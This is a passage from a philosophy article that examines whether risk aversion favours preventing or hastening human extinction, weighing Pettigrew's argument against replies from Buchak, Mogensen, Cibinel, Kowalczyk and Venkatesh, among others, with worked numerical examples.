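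The gap is so large because, when probabilities are tiny, the least risk-averse functions largely determine the average. At one in 100,000, x² is almost flat, so the risk-averse half of the population adds almost nothing to the slope, and the average has about half the slope of a risk-neutral person's function. Halving the weight of the happy future is far too little to cancel a hundredfold advantage. If everyone who isn't risk-neutral has k = 2, the Fund wins once risk-neutral people have more than about 1.8% of the total weight. Risk-inclined people have even more influence. If everyone else has k = 2, someone with k = 0.5 needs only about 1/9,000 of the weight to change the result.

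Pettigrew gives cautious people extra weight, but they would need a lot of it for the Foundation to come out ahead. If the population were split evenly between cautious and risk-neutral people, each cautious person would have to count about 55 times as much as each risk-neutral one. If only one person in ten were risk-neutral, each cautious person would still have to count about six times as much. The hikers' case doesn't support a figure anywhere near 55, and it would be hard to justify even six with it.

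He could switch to averaging exponents, but that rule can overturn a preference everyone shares, as it did with gambles A and B. The better-justified rule favours the Fund.

### Bolder people in a better future

Most of the people affected by the choice don't exist yet, and their attitudes to risk may differ from ours. In the January version, Pettigrew considers whether people are risk-averse because their ancestors evolved in small groups with scarce resources and rare, high-stakes decisions. Those pressures would disappear in a long happy future, and a billion years is long enough for people to evolve to be less risk-averse.

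Pettigrew answers that such a change would be slow, so the happy future would contain many cautious people in the meantime, and that it isn't clear what would make people bolder once the old pressures had gone. The revised Risk Principle also gives extra weight to the more cautious of the possible populations. Finally, he grants that the bold might still prevail in the aggregate, but replies that they are the lucky ones, who live in the good outcome and suffer no harm. The people in the miserable future would have wanted to avoid the gamble, and he thinks these unlucky people should get even more weight.

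This reply has some force, but it changes the principle. People originally received extra weight because they are cautious, and now they receive it because they would end up badly off. Someone who accepts the second reason could give priority to the victims of a miserable future without asking about anyone's risk attitude, and would have to do so even if those victims were willing to take risks.

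### What a cautious donor should fund

Buchak takes a more favourable view of preventing extinction in her 2019 Parfit Memorial Lecture (transcript in Global Priorities Institute 2019). She compares three ways of adding the same expected utility. A health programme makes things slightly better whatever happens. "Existential insurance" makes a catastrophe such as nuclear war less likely. An "existential lottery ticket" raises the small chance of something marvellous, such as settling other galaxies. A risk-averse donor ranks the insurance first, the health programme second and the lottery ticket last, because the insurance improves the worst cases and the lottery ticket improves only the best. A risk-inclined donor ranks them in the opposite order.

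Buchak and Pettigrew differ about what the worst case is. In Buchak's example it is the catastrophe, so caution favours preventing it. Pettigrew adds a future worse than extinction, which makes preventing extinction partly a gamble, because humanity might survive into that future. They therefore disagree about how bad the future could be and how likely that is, and facts about people's risk attitudes can't settle this. Buchak also points out that donors seldom know how much a programme to reduce existential risk changes the probabilities. A donor who dislikes that kind of uncertainty has a separate reason to prefer the health programme.

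Stefánsson argues in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that taking the long view should often make a cautious planner bolder, because caution matters less over a long run of independent gambles. For a planner with R(x) = x², a gamble with a 50% chance of losing one unit of well-being and a 50% chance of gaining two is worth −0.25. The planner would refuse one such gamble or a bundle of two, but should accept a bundle of three independent ones, which is worth about 0.09.

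Stefánsson says that this doesn't extend to gambles that risk extinction, since losing one ends the series. A planner who expects the rest of the series to go well should be more averse to extinction than a short-sighted planner, because there is more to lose. Pettigrew can reply that this assumes a future worth having, which is the point in dispute. But the miserable future looks odd given Stefánsson's condition that the gambles be independent, because in it things go badly for a billion years without a break. If later generations had a fair chance of ending earlier generations' misery, good and bad periods would partly offset each other, and an outcome as bad as −10¹⁹ would be much less likely.

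Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept for the sake of argument that avoiding a miserable future comes first, but deny that one should therefore donate to the Foundation. A donor could instead work directly on what might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the probability of misery is better if that probability moves to a middling or happy future than if it moves to extinction. Direct work would probably also help people alive now. On Pettigrew's numbers, a donation to the Foundation cuts the probability of the miserable future by only about one part in 100,000, so direct work would not have to achieve much to do better.

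A defender of the Foundation might answer that extinction permanently prevents tyranny and cruelty, which could otherwise return. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that people are unlikely to bring about extinction voluntarily, and that violent or destructive methods could leave survivors in a worse world. Trying to hasten extinction might therefore make the kind of future it was meant to prevent more likely.

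Risk aversion weakens one familiar case for delay, that humanity can wait until it knows more and can do more. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets whose civilisations will both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias. If we wait, there is a 50% chance that we will be able to reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there. With k = 2, ending our own civilisation now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though neither planet's gamble is worth taking and waiting might let us prevent the other one. Waiting scores lower because the chance to intervene takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that donors have other options, not that earlier extinction would be worse than later extinction if those were the only two.

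## Can one choice respect the risk attitudes of many people, some of whom may never exist?

The roped hikers all reach the summit or all fall. But when a choice brings good luck to some people and bad luck to others, a chooser can adopt the risk attitude that everybody has and still pick the option that nobody wants. Pettigrew gives an example in *Utilitarianism and risk*. Asa and Bea can each have 2 units of well-being for certain, or they can both face a gamble on a stock index. If the index rises, Asa gets 5 and Bea gets nothing. If it doesn't, Bea gets 5 and Asa gets nothing. Suppose the chances are even and both women have R(x) = x². The gamble is then worth 1.25 to each of them, so both prefer the certain 2. But the gamble always produces a total of 5, and the sure option a total of 4. Someone who cares about total well-being will therefore choose the gamble whatever their attitude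 to risk.

### Totals first or people first

Mogensen traces conflicts like this to the order of two calculations. Pettigrew's chooser works *totals first*, adding up the well-being in each outcome and then applying one collective risk function to the totals. A chooser could instead work *people first*, using each person's own risk function to value that person's prospects and then combining the results. For Asa and Bea, a people-first chooser values the gamble at 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 and the sure option at 4, and so picks the sure option.

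The two orders always agree for risk-neutral people, who maximise expected utility, if the same people exist in every outcome and everyone accepts the same probabilities. If Asa and Bea were risk-neutral, for example, the gamble would be worth 2.5 to each of them, and the sum would equal the expected total of 5. The orders also agree for cautious people who share a single fate, provided the collective risk function is an average of their own. So the cases of the hikers and the party don't support one order over the other.

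Mogensen argues that respecting people's risk attitudes requires evaluating a choice for each person before combining the results across people. Buchak defers to those attitudes because she thinks a choice should be justifiable to each person it affects, and both Asa and Bea would reject the gamble. Mogensen compares overriding them to paternalism, meaning acting for someone's sake without treating her will as authoritative about what to do for her. Paternalists usually believe they know better, so someone who overrides Asa's caution while admitting it is perfectly reasonable has even less of an excuse.

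But assessing each person's prospects first conflicts with *consequentialism*, the family of moral theories in which only the value of outcomes determines what we should do. Mogensen shows this with a case built from the Allais choices. Afryea and Beom-seok have the same cautious attitude, and a draw from 100 tickets decides what each wins. Under option F, Afryea is certain of $1 million and Beom-seok has a 10% chance of $5 million. Under option E, Afryea has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, while Beom-seok has an 11% chance of $1 million. Both prefer F, which gives each the gamble that most people choose in Allais's pairs. But Mogensen arranges the tickets so that, whichever one is drawn, E and F give the same two prizes, though perhaps to different people. If only outcomes matter, and it doesn't matter who gets which prize, there is no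 reason to prefer F.

A utilitarian could use people's wishes to break that tie, since doing so wouldn't reduce well-being. This reply doesn't work in Asa and Bea's case, because giving them what they want lowers well-being by one unit however the index moves.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use a case with the same structure to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose that choosing F over E would make a third person worse off. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify that loss to the third person when the pattern of benefits is the same either way. They think the most promising response is to deny that people's preferences about risk reflect what is best for them. The third person's complaint is strong but not decisive, because someone who values autonomy apart from well-being could answer that letting two people have the prospects they would choose for themselves is worth a small loss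 to a third.

### Overriding a unanimous preference

*Ex ante Pareto* is the principle that we shouldn't reject an option that everyone affected prefers before the outcome is known. People might all prefer an option because they are misinformed, so Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, restricts the principle to cases where those affected share the chooser's evidence, know what is good for them and have reasonable attitudes to risk. He thinks the restricted principle is very hard to resist. Asa and Bea seem to meet these conditions, and Pettigrew's chooser violates the principle.

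Pettigrew considered this objection in the August 2022 version and replied that maximising expected total utility violates the principle too. In his example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly cautious, with k = 1.4. A gamble on a fair coin adds 12 units of utility on heads and takes away 8 on tails. Option A gives the gamble to Ann and nothing to Bob. Option B gives the gamble to Bob and a certain 1 unit to Ann. Both prefer A, since Ann values A at 2 and B at 1, while Bob values A at 0 and B at −0.42. But the total is one unit higher under B whether the coin lands heads or tails, so every plausible rule for pursuing the greatest total favours B.

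Pettigrew notes that Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 how to construct such an example from any two prospects that two people rank in opposite ways. We first give each person the prospect they prefer. If we then propose swapping the prospects and adding a small enough bonus, both people will oppose the change, even though it would make the total larger in every outcome. Ann and Bob disagree about the gamble because of their risk attitudes, but two people could also disagree because they hold different, equally reasonable beliefs about the coin.

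Pettigrew blames the conflict on allowing people to have different attitudes to risk. That can't be the whole explanation, since Asa and Bea have the same attitude, as do Afryea and Beom-seok. The conflict can also arise among people with identical attitudes, if they aren't risk-neutral about their own well-being.

Still, Pettigrew is right about expected utility, so a longtermist who maximises expected total well-being can't appeal to ex ante Pareto against him. Mogensen accepts this. He objects that Pettigrew's chooser adopts Asa and Bea's risk attitude out of respect for them and then does what neither wants, whereas the longtermist never claimed to defer to them.

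### Justifying the attitude or the choice

In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew answers that the chooser must justify the risk attitude to people, not (or at least not primarily) the choice itself. He again compares this to choosing for reasonable people who disagree about probabilities. A chooser might use some combination of their probabilities and defend it to each of them. This doesn't require valuing anything besides well-being, and Pettigrew thinks combining risk attitudes doesn't either. If Asa and Bea protest that they both preferred the sure option, the chooser can reply that "you were not considering the same decision problem I was". Each of them was comparing what she would get, while the chooser was comparing totals.

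This reply makes Pettigrew's position consistent, but it gives Asa and Bea's caution no influence on the choice, because the gamble has the higher total under every risk function. Mogensen makes a similar point about Afryea and Beom-seok. Telling them that no option does better than E by their shared attitude does not defend E, because the same would be true by any other attitude. People's caution can affect Pettigrew's chooser only when the total is uncertain, as in the choice between his two charities.

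The reply also creates a difficulty for that choice, because Asa's caution is an attitude to gambles with her own life. If the chooser faces a different problem, it isn't obvious that the same attitude should apply. Asa might refuse to gamble with her own well-being but be happy for humanity to gamble on a larger total, or the reverse. Mogensen notes that Buchak's book tentatively assumes that each person has the same risk function for every kind of decision. Pettigrew seems to need that assumption, but the studies he cites to show that most people are risk-averse don't test it.

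Mogensen responded to Pettigrew in the version of his own paper that the journal *Noûs* published in 2024. He argues that if the pursuit of good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, and it doesn't favour any one reasonable risk attitude, then morality doesn't either. A duty to use the attitudes of the people affected must then have some other basis, such as respect for persons. But Mogensen finds it implausible that a compelling ideal of respect would give people a say in the risk function and still let the chooser do what they all oppose.

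The first of these points is partly a dispute about what counts as consequentialism. Pettigrew can add a duty of respect to a utilitarian theory of value, whatever we call the result. But he is addressing total utilitarians, and nothing in their theory of value requires this duty. Those who accept it out of respect for people have a reason to assess each person's prospects before combining them, whereas Pettigrew's comparison of the charities adds up everyone's wellbeing in each outcome before applying attitudes to risk.

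Cibinel describes another way to honour unanimous preferences, which keeps a broadly consequentialist framework but questions *welfarism*, the view that only people's welfare matters to how good an outcome is. Suppose we can either give two people 5 units each or flip a coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets nothing. By ex ante Pareto, the coin flip is better if both people like risk, and the equal split is better if both are cautious. But a policy can't be better unless its outcome is better in at least one possible state of the world. So whether 10 and 0 is a better outcome than 5 and 5 depends on the people's risk attitudes, even though the welfare levels are the same whichever attitudes they have.

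In the case of Asa and Bea, this approach could rank 5 and 0 as a worse outcome than 2 and 2, which would allow a consequentialist to choose the sure option. But Cibinel proves that such theories either neglect the value of welfare in an important way or give some people's welfare priority over others' because of their risk attitudes, even when nothing is at risk. A total utilitarian can't accept the approach in any case, since total utilitarianism is a form of welfarism.

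### People who exist in only some outcomes

The people in Pettigrew's long happy future are mostly not the people in his long miserable one. If the same people lived in both, working people first might make little difference to the choice between the charities, because nearly everyone does well in one future and badly in the other. To value a person's prospects, however, we need to know how well off they are in every possible outcome. Mogensen argues that someone who exists in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so their risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined and can't be combined with other people's. Working totals first avoids this problem, since we can add up the welfare of whoever exists in each outcome. But if Mogensen is right about Afryea and Beom-seok, working totals first isn't a way of respecting people's risk attitudes.

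One response is to consider only the risk attitudes of people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this reasonable. On this view, justifying our choices to particular people is one part of morality, and the effects on people who may never exist belong to another, more impersonal part. But in a choice about extinction, the people who are certain to exist are mostly those alive now, so the attitudes of nearly everyone in Pettigrew's billion-year futures would not count.

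Some philosophers hold instead that a person has a welfare level of zero in outcomes where they don't exist. Mogensen finds this incredible, since he thinks a non-existent person can no more have a welfare level than logic can have a temperature. Another reason to reject the view comes from a calculation that isn't his. Suppose you will have one child, whose life is certain to be worth 1, but any of a million possible children is equally likely to be the one. If each has k = 2, each child's prospects are worth a millionth of a millionth, and together they add up to only a millionth. If the child's life is instead certain to be worth −1, the prospects add up to about −2. The method counts misery double and happiness for almost nothing, just because we don't know which child it will be. Nobody should accept this method, though it would favour the Quiet End Foundation much more strongly than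 Pettigrew's does.

A more promising idea is to value each person's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists, add up the results for that population, and then apply the risk function again across the possible populations. Mogensen rejects this too, using an example from Timothy Luke Williamson. In the example, three states of the world are equally likely, and everyone has k = 2. Options G and H differ only in the third state, where H adds a person called Csaba.

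| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | doesn't exist under G; 1 under H |

Under G, each state has a different population, so once we know who exists, we know how well off they are. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, which makes G worth about 6.67. Under H, the second and third states have the same population. Given that all three people exist, Afryea and Beom-seok each have a 50% chance of 10, which is worth 2.5, and Csaba has a 50% chance of 1, which is worth 0.25. The value for that population is therefore 5.25, although its total is at least 10 in both states, and H is worth only about 4.56. Adding somebody with a life worth living makes the option look much worse, even though everyone else fares the same. This happens because the method applies caution twice to H, within a population and then between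 populations, but only once to G. If we instead add up everyone's welfare in each state first, H ranks above G, by 6.78 to 6.67.

Mogensen says he knows of no principle that respects people's risk attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it isn't, but he doesn't prove that none exists.

### When the choice determines the attitudes

A chooser who calculates totals first must still decide whose attitudes go into the collective risk function, which is hard when the choice itself affects who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh develop this difficulty from the *non-identity problem*, which starts from Derek Parfit's observation that many policies affect which people exist as well as how well off they are.

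In their case "Earlier or Later?", you can have a child in your turbulent twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up to be cautious. Or you can have a different child in your stable thirties who is certain to be satisfied and will grow up to love risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a very happy life is worth 10, a very unhappy one −2 and a satisfied one 3. The gamble is then worth 1 by the cautious child's attitude (k = 2) and about 6.5 by the bold child's (k = 0.5), compared with 3 for the satisfied life. So whichever child you have, the other choice was better by the risk attitude of the one person you have affected.

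So whatever you do will be wrong, and you can't tell which option is right without knowing which one you will choose. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find it puzzling that having a child who is certain to live a satisfied life could be wrong simply because the child will like risk.

A natural fix is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if you chose it. Philosophers often treat changing preferences this way. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention Pettigrew's case of a writer whose standards will rise so much if she writes a novel that she will wish she hadn't. She would still be more satisfied with her life if she wrote it than if she didn't, so on this approach she should write it. The fix also gives a sensible answer for the two children. With the numbers above, the earlier child's prospects are worth 1 by that child's attitude, and the later child's are worth 3 by the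 later child's attitude, so you should wait.

But the repair goes wrong in "City or Suburb?", where your child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy wherever you live. If you settle in the suburb, you will have a cautious child, and if you settle in the city, you will have a different child, who is bold. The suburb is slightly more pleasant to grow up in, so suppose the city child's life will be worth 10 or −2 and the suburban child's 11 or −1. The suburb is better by both attitudes: its value is 2 against the city's 1 by the cautious attitude, and about 7.5 against 6.5 by the bold one. Yet if you judge each option by the attitude it would produce, you compare 2 for the suburb with about 6.5 for the city, and you move to the city. You would also be using different risk attitudes for different options, which is irrational according to Buchak's theory.

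These cases are a bigger problem for a chooser who uses only the attitudes of the people who will actually exist than for one who follows the revised Risk Principle. The principle's last clause combines the attitudes of all the possible populations into one risk function, which the chooser can apply to every option. Any average of the two children's risk functions favours the suburb. In "Earlier or Later?", the earlier child's gamble is worth about 3.7 on an equal average, so the principle favours having the child earlier unless the cautious child's attitudes get more than about 1.7 times the weight of the bold child's.

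One problem with this answer is that the chooser must weight each population by its probability, which here depends on what the chooser decides. Another is that the resulting risk function partly reflects the attitude of a child who will never exist, and it is hard to see how we could owe that child respect.

### A risk that every population would refuse

Pettigrew expects that combining the attitudes of different possible populations will generally be difficult. But he is certain that if you would refuse a risk for each possible population on its own, you should also refuse it when you don't know which population your choice will affect. If someone choosing between the charities would refuse the risk for each population, they wouldn't have to decide how much weight to give each one.

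Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the condition is unlikely to hold. They say it requires every possible population to be risk-averse overall, but Pettigrew's wording is stricter, because a risk-averse population might still accept the risk. On his numbers, a population with a collective k of 1.3 is risk-averse and still favours the Happy Future Fund. Every possible population would have to be more cautious than that, including those that might live over a billion years. If we average people's risk functions, a small risk-neutral minority could make a population favour the Fund.

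Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that their puzzles still arise if every population is risk-averse, as long as some are more risk-averse than others. That is true if we judge each option by the attitudes it would produce. If the city child were mildly cautious, with k = 1.2, the city would still score higher, by about 3.2 to 2. But this doesn't count against Pettigrew's condition, which would favour the suburb because it is better by both children's attitudes.

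It is less clear what it would mean for a population that exists in only one future to refuse a gamble between futures. Each hiker could gain or lose by going on, since each might reach the summit or be injured. But most people in the long miserable future exist only in that future, so they have no chance of living in the happy one. A chooser can still apply these people's risk function to the totals, but that shows how they might judge a gamble with humanity's future, which may differ from how they would gamble with their own lives.
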